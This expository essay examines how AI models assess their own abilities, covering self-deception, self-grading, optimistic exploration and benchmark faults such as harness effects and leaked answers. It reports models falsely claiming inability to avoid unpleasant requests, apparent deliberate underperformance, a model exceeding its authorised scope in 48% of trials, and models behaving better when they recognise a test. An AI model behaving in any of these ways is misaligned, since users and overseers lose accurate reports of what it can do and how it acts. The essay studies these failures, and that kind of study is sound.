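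The document acknowledges that Claude might not always meet these aims. They rule out false modesty as well as boasting. Claude Opus 4.7's 23-point underestimate in LADDER therefore falls short of the aim of calibration, even if missing evidence caused it and the model did not slant anything.

### Saying "cannot" instead of "will not"

The best-known examples of models misreporting an ability with an apparent motive come from Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a short research note from 2025. The researcher asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, morality aside, it was "physically" able to draw various things using text characters, and told it that it didn't have to draw anything. The model said it could draw a cat, a mango or a person skiing. When the subject was a bomb, death or tear gas, it said it had no ability to create visual art of any kind.

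The researcher tried pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the model claimed the ability for the pleasant subject and denied it for the unpleasant one, and it never did the reverse. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not show this pattern for drawing.

In a second example, Claude 3.5 Haiku "searched" the software site GitHub for projects about delicious fish, but said it could not search for projects about rotten fish. The refusal was accurate, because the model had no internet access. An early version of another Claude model could operate a computer, but when a researcher asked it to find photos of them online, it said it had no internet access. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser. It clicked on the text editor next to Firefox, though other copies had hit the Firefox icon almost every time.

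The drawing example meets some of Mele's conditions. The denial was false, and the pleasantness of the subject affected the answer even though it was irrelevant to the model's ability. But the prompt contained no record of past drawings, so the model had no body of evidence to slant. It is also unclear whether the model believed what it said in any useful sense. It may have learned from training that unpleasant requests call for a refusal, and that refusals often begin with "I do not have the ability". In that case it was producing a stock phrase, which is neither self-deception nor a deliberate lie. Anthropic makes no strong claim about why this happens or how often.

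When a model says it can't draw a bomb, researchers can test whether it believes this by checking whether the denial affects its other decisions. A model that truly underestimated its drawing ability should also predict a low score for its drawing, and should give up some reward to have a better artist do the job. If it denied the ability but bet on its own success, the denial would only be a way of declining the request.

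A missing ability and a false denial of one need different remedies. A developer who believed the denial might train the model to draw, which it can already do. The denials would then continue unless the training also changed how the model refuses.

### The argument that self-deception blocks improvement

The case against self-deception has four steps:

1. To improve, a learner has to find its weaknesses.
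2. A learner that directs its own practice finds them through its self-assessment.
3. Self-deception keeps out unfavourable evidence in particular.
4. The learner therefore practises the wrong things and keeps changes that did not work.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used there for a different purpose, illustrates how self-deception can prevent improvement. Ellen says that she is doing well in biology, but she avoids looking at her test results, rushes off when her teacher tries to discuss her grades, and leaves the teacher's email unopened. She cannot revise the topics she got wrong because she has avoided finding out which ones they are.

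The third step matters because not every false self-assessment would do this kind of damage. The model in an earlier example had success rates of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% in four domains. If it overrates itself by ten points in every domain, it still knows that the fourth is its weakest and can practise there. If it explains away its failures in the last two domains and estimates 90%, 80%, 80% and 80%, it no longer knows where to start. In LADDER's terms, a learner choosing what to practise can tolerate bias but not shape error. A uniform overestimate does harm when the learner is deciding whether to stop practising, because it will think it has reached its target before it has.

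The same is true of judging changes. Suppose a learner tries out changes to its methods, half of which raise its success rate by two points and half of which lower it by two. It keeps the changes that it judges to be improvements. The average gain per change tried, in percentage points, is

gain = share of helpful changes kept − share of harmful changes kept

A learner that keeps 80% of the helpful changes and 20% of the harmful ones gains 0.6 points per change. One that keeps 95% of both kinds gains nothing, however many changes it tries. But a learner that overrates its work by 20 points both before and after each change can still tell whether the change helped. The harm comes from a bias that favours the new version, such as pride in the latest work.

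Finding a weakness helps only if practice can fix it, and the hardest tasks may be too hard to learn from.

### Learning with and without self-assessment

The second step is the most limited, since many learners do not direct their own practice. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) sort self-improving systems by who controls the learning, meaning who assesses the learner's abilities, plans what and how to learn, and evaluates progress. They call the process intrinsic when the learner does these things and extrinsic when a procedure designed by people does them.

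STaR, a method from 2022, is their main example of the extrinsic kind. The model starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of questions that come with answers but no reasoning. It writes out its reasoning for each question and gives an answer. The procedure keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and trains the model on it. For some questions, it supplies the answer as a hint and has the model write reasoning that leads to it. Then the cycle repeats.

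In STaR, the model never assesses its abilities or its progress. Its answers are checked against an answer key, so STaR would select the same training examples whether the model claimed to be perfect at arithmetic or hopeless at it. Most of the training methods in the previous section work the same way. Self-deception cannot block improvement where an outside procedure chooses the tasks and scores the results.

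Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the building game Minecraft, writes new skills as short programs and stores them in a library. It tracks what it can do and chooses its own next task by considering which tasks are new and which it could learn. According to Liu and van der Schaar, it outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by an expert. If Voyager wrongly counted mining iron among the skills it already had, it might never practise it.

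Voyager directs its own learning, but it has little room to deceive itself because the game supplies most of the evidence. It measures progress by the number of distinct skills in its library and the items it has crafted, and the game shows whether it has an item such as an iron pickaxe. The argument about self-deception is strongest for a learner that both chooses its practice and marks its own work, particularly on open-ended tasks with no clear test of success.

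Liu and van der Schaar expect more systems to resemble that learner. They argue that fixed outside procedures break down when a learner moves to a field without a ready answer key, or when it outgrows a procedure that suited it earlier. Their evidence is three case studies, and they acknowledge that the comparison needs systematic tests. They also reject full independence, partly because a learner in sole charge could get stuck in a loop and stop improving. They suggest that people and agents share the work. For instance, people could set goals and limits, and the agent could manage its learning within them.

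### When a model marks its own work

Some training methods have a model generate answers, judge them, and learn from the ones it approves. Whether this helps depends on how well the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it approves a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Among the approved answers,

odds of being right = original odds × (t ÷ f)

If a model is trained on the answers it approves, its judgement helps when it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if half the answers are right, and the model approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, three-quarters of the approved answers are right, so they are better training material than the full set. If it approves 90% of the wrong answers too, only half of the approved answers are right, and training on them teaches the model nothing new about which answers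 are right. A stricter model that approves 45% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones also gets a set that is three-quarters right, but half as large. Leniency is harmful only when the model approves wrong answers at nearly the same rate as right ones.

In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues used the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between a model's ability to solve tasks and its ability to evaluate its answers. Liu and van der Schaar cite their work as evidence that a fixed loop of self-improvement becomes less effective once the first ability outpaces the second. This is a serious obstacle to improvement, but it doesn't require self-deception, because a model that can't detect an error has no unwelcome evidence to explain away.

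In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers in tasks such as translation and mathematical reasoning. All six tended to overrate their own output, and the bias grew as they revised. Revision made the text more fluent, but the models' scores for their work did not reliably match its quality. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

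A learner with this growing bias would keep harmful changes, as in the fourth step of the argument. But the models in that research are old, and the newer models that reviewed each other's patches for Kaddour and colleagues did not consistently prefer their own. When a model does prefer its own work, this could also be a cold bias, since the model may find its own phrasing more probable and mistake that for quality.

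### Using self-assessment to choose training data

The most direct evidence that accurate self-assessment helps a model improve is an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They took a model trained to decide whether to solve or delegate a question, and used it to predict which questions the original model should study next.

They trained the predictor on general science questions and then ran it on 50,000 medical exam questions. For each one, they calculated how strongly the model leaned towards delegating. They also measured how improbable the original model found the correct answer, a quantity known as the loss, and discarded the fifth of questions with the lowest loss and the fifth with the highest. From the rest, they picked the questions that the model most wanted to delegate and trained the original model on those. Accuracy on 500 other medical questions was as follows, where the percentages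 are the share of the 50,000 questions used for training:

| Training questions | Qwen3-1.7B: 5% | 10% | 20% | Qwen3-4B: 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Lowest loss | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Chosen by self-assessment | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without any medical training, the smaller model scored 0.40 and the larger one 0.42. Training on all 50,000 questions raised the scores to 0.44 and 0.48. The larger model therefore did better with 2,500 questions chosen by self-assessment than with the whole set. Random questions from the same middle range of loss gave 0.44 at both of the smaller training-set sizes, so discarding questions with very high or very low loss does not explain the gain.

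The smaller model gained little or nothing over random selection. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the smaller model's differences of zero to three points could be due to chance. The larger model's lead of 12 to 14 points is too big to be due to chance.

The experiment also supports the qualification that practice can't fix some weaknesses. Training on the questions with the highest loss worked badly for both models. At the 5% size, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.27. Yang and colleagues suggest that such questions may be noisy or unlearnable.

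It is less certain what the larger model learned, because some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer briefly. The researchers limited each test answer to 256 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could run out of space before answering. Shorter answers would explain why training helped at all, but they would explain the differences between selection methods only if some sets of questions taught brevity better than others.

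The experiment does not show that a *false* self-assessment would have blocked improvement. Yang and colleagues did not run the natural comparison, in which an overconfident, untrained model chooses its own questions. Random selection, which uses no self-assessment, did no harm. Even a badly self-deceived model might have learned something, because the medical questions came with correct answers.

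### Whether flattering errors can help

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argue that people who overrate themselves attempt and achieve more than they would with accurate beliefs. They call these beliefs "positive illusions". Such illusions are common. Mele quotes a survey of a million high school seniors in which 70% rated their leadership ability above average and only 2% rated it below. Critics point out that feeling good about oneself is not the same as doing well. The surveys don't show which people are wrong, or whether they slanted any evidence.

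The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole described in 2002 how overconfidence could help someone who gives up too easily. Suppose a person values success at a task at 100 and avoiding the effort at 40, and the true chance of success is 60%. The average benefit of trying is 60, so the person should try. But people often give too little weight to future rewards. Someone who counts them at 60% of their value sees a benefit of 36, which is less than 40, and does not try. If this person believed the chance of success was 70%, the benefit would look like 42 and they would try.

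The false belief helps only because it offsets another fault. Barkan and colleagues found something similar in the paid-work game, where the models' caution offset some of their overconfidence. But two errors that cancel in one task may add up in another. A language model's developer usually has a better way to make it try harder, which is to tell it to, or reward it for trying, without distorting its estimates of its own ability.

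The best case for optimism comes from the mathematics of learning by trial. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. If it always picks the one with the best record, it may never discover that another is better. A standard solution is to score each option by an optimistic guess, called an upper confidence bound:

score = success rate so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

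Here N is the total number of trials and n is the number of trials of that option. The second term is a bonus for options the learner has rarely tried. Liu and van der Schaar list such methods among the ways agents explore.

Suppose that after 100 trials a learner has used one method 96 times with a 60% success rate, and another four times with one success. The familiar method scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.31, or 0.91. The new one scores 0.25 plus a bonus of 1.52, or 1.77, so the learner tries it again. The new method's bonus shrinks as the learner keeps trying it. If it still succeeded only 25% of the time, its score by its fortieth trial would be about 0.75 and the familiar method's about 0.92, so the learner would have switched back before then.

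An optimistic learner can overrate its ability at tasks it has not tried and still count every result. Its optimism then affects which tasks it attempts, but not how it interprets the results. A self-deceived learner discounts failures that should lower its estimate of its ability. Optimism can therefore speed up learning, but it is safe only if the learner corrects its estimate when it fails. Self-deception, which is defined by biased handling of evidence, removes that correction.

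### Why underrating can last longer

A learner that overrates itself gets evidence of its error when it attempts tasks and fails, but one that underrates itself may decline the tasks and get no evidence. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the "hot stove effect" in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either.

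Even a learner that handles all its evidence correctly can fall into this trap. Suppose an agent accepts database jobs as long as it estimates at least a 50% chance of success. It starts with a weak prior of 50%, worth two imaginary attempts with one success. Its estimate after s successes and f failures is then

(1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f)

This falls below 50% as soon as the failures outnumber the successes. From then on the agent declines every database job, so its estimate never changes again. If its true success rate is 60%, the probability that its failures will at some point outnumber its successes is

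0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Two-thirds of such agents will therefore end up refusing work they should accept, usually after a few unlucky jobs at the start. An agent with a true rate of 40% will also stop eventually, which is the right decision for it. The rule always corrects an agent that overrates itself in the end, but it can leave an agent underrating itself permanently.

An optimistic start helps. If the agent begins at 80%, with a prior equivalent to four successes in five attempts, it stops only when its failures exceed its successes by four. The agent with a 60% success rate has a (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁴ chance of stopping, or about 20%. But an agent with a 40% success rate will accept 20 jobs on average before it stops, instead of five. If each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, it would lose $4 on average instead of $1.

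The paid-work game had this structure, since models received verdicts only on the jobs they accepted. Many real products have it too. A model that tells users it cannot draw produces no drawings to grade, and an agent that hands over every hard repair gets no evidence that it could have done some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its ability by 68 points, and if it acted on that estimate, the error would be very hard to correct from its own experience.

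Flattering self-deception lasts longer than false modesty when a learner chooses what to study, whereas the reverse is true when an agent chooses which jobs to accept. A learner that practises what it believes it is bad at will soon discover any skill it has underrated, because it will keep succeeding. It won't discover which skills it overrates, because it never practises them. Ellen, for example, won't find out that she overrates her ability in biology while she spends her evenings on chemistry.

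In both cases, the solution is to collect results that the learner's own choices would not produce. A developer can have an agent attempt a small random share of the jobs it would decline, without delivering the work to the user, and can test a random share of the skills it claims to have mastered. If the agent wrongly declines 200 jobs a month, attempting 5% of them would yield about ten results. If its true success rate is 60%, about six of those attempts would succeed, which is enough to cast doubt on an estimate of 20% within the month. The agent could still underrate itself by dismissing those successes as luck, so it is safer to have a program count them and update the estimate.

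## When the evaluations themselves mislead

Even a model that adjusts its view of its abilities perfectly to its evaluation results will be wrong about itself if those results are wrong, or if they are accurate but come from different work than the job it is considering.

Suppose an agent can solve 90% of the tasks in a test, but the answer key is wrong for a third of the tasks, so the scoring program rejects the agent's correct solutions to them. Its measured success rate will be about 60%. Suppose the agent also starts with the Beta(8, 2) prior from the earlier example, which has an average of 80%. As it gets more evidence, its estimate should move further from the true 90%, falling to about 67% after 20 tasks and 61% after 200.

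Earlier sections described unreliable user feedback and training labels that go stale. Published benchmarks have other faults. Many of these faults have turned up in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI.

### Results that go out of date

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025 and contains research-level problems. Soon afterwards, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model, o4-mini, had solved three of the 48 private problems (6.3%), while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had solved none. GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro to 38%.

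OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that the new model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved 40 of 41 problems, or 97.6%. 量子位's news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) adds that AI systems had now solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

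The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven. These changes can't explain the rise, because even if o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems and kept its three earlier successes, it would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%.

A model trained mainly on text from 2025 would therefore have read that AI fails at nearly all research-level mathematics, and it might turn down work it could do. Discounting the old scores, as suggested earlier for a predecessor's results, would not help enough. If Astra began with a prior of 50%, weighted as two attempts, and counted o4-mini's 48 attempts as 12 of its own, it would estimate its chance of solving a Tier 4 problem at about 12%. After solving ten in a row, it would raise that estimate to only 49%.

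The obvious remedy is to keep writing new tests. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages and had thirty experts grade the proofs. GPT-6 Astra's results on the three tests were very different:

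| Test | What the model has to do | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | Compute the answer to a research-level problem | 40 of 41 |
| First Proof, third batch | Write a proof that experts accept | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Settle an open problem with a computer-checked proof | 2 of 68 |

All three results could appear in a capability profile as "research mathematics". A model given only the first result would predict that it could settle open problems, and one given only the third might refuse problems it could easily solve.

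New tests also have drawbacks. Expert grading is slow, so the tests are often small. Seven successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. Their results also go out of date. The OpenAI system in First Proof's October test solved two more problems than its predecessor had in the previous batch, only months earlier.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

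The first section described a coding model whose score changed by about ten points when it moved to a different harness. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, vary much more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The scores were as follows:

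| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in one harness and hardly any in the other. So even a general claim such as "I do better when I think for longer" needs to specify the harness.

An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the model's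 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so they are not success rates. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, but Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score only 48%. If Astra took 62.7% as its chance of finishing a game, it would misread its own result.

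People also often repeat scores without the conditions that produced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning. A later model that learns about Astra from such articles will encounter the 99.9% figure many times, but rarely with the conditions that produced it.

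ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the better measure. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal interface to compare companies' models fairly. Bigio and Sanders recommend the settings that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is stronger for self-assessment, at least when the model runs in those products. A model running in another company's basic harness should give more weight to the Standard result. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels.

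The number of attempts also matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. Although the score was the same, the model must have solved only four problems both times, so a third of the successes in each run did not recur in the other. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch AI's own software, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

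A benchmark score is much higher if a problem counts as solved when any model solves it in any run. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems, but at least one model had solved 57% of them in at least one run. The larger figure helps forecasters judge what later models may do, but it is far too high as an estimate of how likely one model is to succeed in a single attempt.

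To be useful as self-knowledge, a result should therefore come with a record of:

- the exact model, the date and the version of the test;
- the prompt, harness and tools;
- the reasoning effort and any limit on tokens, time or money;
- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and how many had to succeed;
- what the score measures, and how the scorer treated crashes and missing answers.

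Epoch AI publishes much of the set-up it uses to test models on FrontierMath. A model can run Python code, each call can last up to 30 seconds, and the conversation ends after a million tokens. Few users will reproduce those conditions, but they can at least see how their own set-up differs.

However, separating results by set-up leaves fewer results for each estimate. An agent with 200 results can estimate one overall success rate with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. If those results are split evenly across ten set-ups, it has only 20 for each, and the typical error grows to about 11 points. Repeating the tests would reduce the error but can be expensive. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so ten would cost about $260,000.

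### Faulty keys, leaked answers and shortcuts

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42% of the set. Researchers had been using those problems for more than a year to compare models.

Such errors usually make a model look weaker than it is, because a correct solution won't match a wrong key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two cases from January 2026. On one problem, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. On another, the problem statement was wrong. Each problem was worth about two percentage points on Tier 4. Epoch AI could regrade the first from saved answers, but it had to run the second again. It did this only for models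 that had scored above 10%, so the rest kept their old marks on that problem.

Technical limits can lower a score too. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It also marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on three of 48 Tier 4 problems after repeated connection failures. A model that learned from these scores would treat those connection failures as evidence of mathematical weakness.

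Poor prompting has a similar effect. Wang gave Mistral Large questions from MIRROR in three formats. It answered 52% correctly with no special instructions, 62% when it had to put its answer and a confidence rating in a fixed format, and 75% when it had to bet points on the answer. Some of the difference may come from the scoring program, which has to find the answer in whatever the model writes. When Wang checked 50 labels from this experiment by hand, five had errors from this step. The betting and plain-answer figures are both success rates, so the gap between them doesn't measure confidence, though Wang treats it as a sign of overconfidence. A model can also hold back on purpose, which lowers its score without changing what it can do.

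Other faults inflate scores. If the questions and answers have leaked into a model's training text, the model may recall a solution that it could not have worked out. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it hasn't. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of those held back, the opposite of what a leak would cause. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of those held back.

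Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test could easily miss a leak that raised the score on shared problems by 20 percentage points. With 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, the difference has a standard error of about 14 points.

The drop was larger in cybersecurity, where noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have remembered published flaws, or the new version may be harder. In either case, Astra's estimate of its own success rate against flaws that nobody has described before should be below 100%.

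A model can also get the right answer by an easier route than the test's designers intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. FrontierMath allows literature searches, so this was a fair success, but it is weak evidence that the model could solve a similar problem without such a paper. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so a solution that relies on a shortcut gets the same score as one that doesn't.

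Experts who read the whole solution can tell the difference more often. First Proof's reviewers graded correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately, and found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. The scoring also penalised wrong answers more than missing ones, which rewards a system for recognising when it has failed. Automatic scoring can easily adopt this penalty, but not the careful reading.

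Private problems and audits reduce these faults without removing them. Testers have to send a private problem to the model, often through the developer's own servers. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for this reason. Audits are probably better at finding answer keys that reject good answers than ones that accept bad answers, because people recheck a problem when a strong model repeatedly "fails" it but are less likely to recheck one that a model passes undeservedly.

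### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A test result describes a model's ordinary work only if the model behaves the same way in both. FrontierMath is openly a test. Its prompt includes the scoring rule of one point for a correct answer, the token limits, and advice to plan, summarise progress and verify the answer before submitting. If a model takes more care when it expects to be scored, its result will reflect that extra care.

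Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 60% of the others, and that the tasks are otherwise equally hard. If it recognises a share r of the test tasks, its measured success rate will be

0.8r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.2r

The measured rate is 70% if the model recognises half the tasks as tests and 80% if it recognises all of them. In ordinary work, where it rarely expects a test, its success rate is close to 60%. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reduce this error.

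The problem is more serious for conduct, because a model may know which behaviour the testers want. OpenAI reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The rates alone can't show whether the behaviour really improved or Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test. Exceeding the authorised scope also matters for judging ability, since an agent that reaches a goal this way has not shown that it could do so within its scope.

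Testers can take tasks from real work, or run the same task with and without the signs of a test. For FrontierMath, they could remove the sentences about points from one version, but they would need to keep the advice about planning and checking in both. Otherwise, a lower score might only show that the advice was useful. Even then, a model might recognise the task from its style without mentioning this in its reasoning. A difference between the two versions would show that test cues matter, but finding no difference would not prove that the model had treated either one as ordinary work.

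### Results from one domain used in another

An accurate result may still mislead if it measures a different skill from the one being judged. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on scales that each combine several benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

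Wang's Experiment 2 in MIRROR tested whether models' self-knowledge carries over to new tasks. Eleven models attempted about 150 tasks each. Each task required an unstated skill. For example, a question might require arithmetic without looking like an arithmetic question. Wang then correlated each model's earlier accuracy in the hidden domain with signs of its confidence on the new task, such as its bets or its decisions to skip. The average size of the correlations ranged from 0.019 to 0.175. Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not meaningfully cross domain boundaries.

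The low figures suggest that the models' confidence had little to do with their record in the hidden domain. However, the experiment correlated past accuracy with *confidence* on the new tasks, not with success on them, so we can't tell whether the past results were a good guide to success that the models failed to use, or no guide at all. Wang also ignored the sign of each correlation, so a model that was more confident in its weaker domains would get credit for transfer. Ignoring the sign also raises the scores. With 150 unrelated pairs of numbers, the correlation would average about 0.065 in size by chance, and four of the 11 models scored close to that or lower.

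### Tasks that combine two skills

Even reliable results in two domains don't settle how a model will do on a task that needs both. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two skills on 80 of 100 tasks, and that a task succeeds exactly when both skills do. If the two skills fail on the same 20 tasks, the model solves 80. If they fail on different tasks, there are 40 failures and it solves 60. If the failures are unrelated, it solves about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In general,

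joint success rate = 0.64 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between success at the two skills. It can range here from −0.25 to 1, which gives the limits of 60% and 80%. The separate scores contain no information about ρ, so a model that knows only those scores can't narrow the range.

Real tasks often require more than the two skills. A model may also have to notice that it needs the second skill, or pass a result from one step to the next without an error, and these requirements can push the success rate below 60%. If either skill is enough by itself, the rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The range also widens as a task gets longer. An agent that succeeds at each of ten necessary steps 95% of the time could have an overall success rate between 50% and 95%, or about 60% if the failures are independent.

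In Experiment 3, Wang asked models to predict their success on tasks that combined two of MIRROR's eight domains. The first version had 15 models and about 25 tasks. The second had 16 models and 112 tasks, four for each of the 28 possible pairs of domains. In the second version, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%, so each was overconfident by more than 19 points.

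Wang's main measure is how much larger the error is, on average, on a combined task than in one of its domains alone. It ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 in the first version and from 0.434 to 0.758 in the second. Wang takes this to show that models cannot predict their performance on such tasks.

The measure exaggerates the failure if each model attempted each combined task only once, as the counts in the results suggest. The outcome of a single attempt is 0 or 1, so even a perfect probability looks wrong. Consider a model that has a 54% chance on every task and correctly says so. It is off by 0.46 when it succeeds and by 0.54 when it fails, and its average error is

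0.54 × 0.46 + 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

A perfectly calibrated model could score about 0.50 on Wang's measure, which is within the range of both experiments. The single-domain error is less affected by this problem, because accuracy in a domain is an average over many questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is much better evidence of overconfidence.

The models also made their predictions without seeing their scores in the separate domains, so the experiment shows that their unaided guesses were too high, but not whether they could have combined two known success rates sensibly. Language models wrote the questions, which may contain errors. The detailed results for the second version list only 12 of the 16 models.

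A developer who needs the joint rate can measure it by having the model attempt combined tasks, but the number of attempts required grows quickly. Fifty attempts at each of MIRROR's 28 pairs of domains would total 1,400 and still leave a typical error of about seven percentage points per pair. There are another 56 combinations of three domains.

A less demanding approach is to set some results aside, predict them from the rest using several rules, and see which rule predicts best. For combined tasks, the rules could include the product of the two success rates, the lower of the two, and the model's overall average, which did well in Yin and colleagues' tests. But a rule that works on held-out benchmark questions may fail on real work for any of the reasons above. The developer should therefore hold out recent jobs from the agent's use, have someone check the outcomes, and repeat the comparison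 when the jobs or the harness change.
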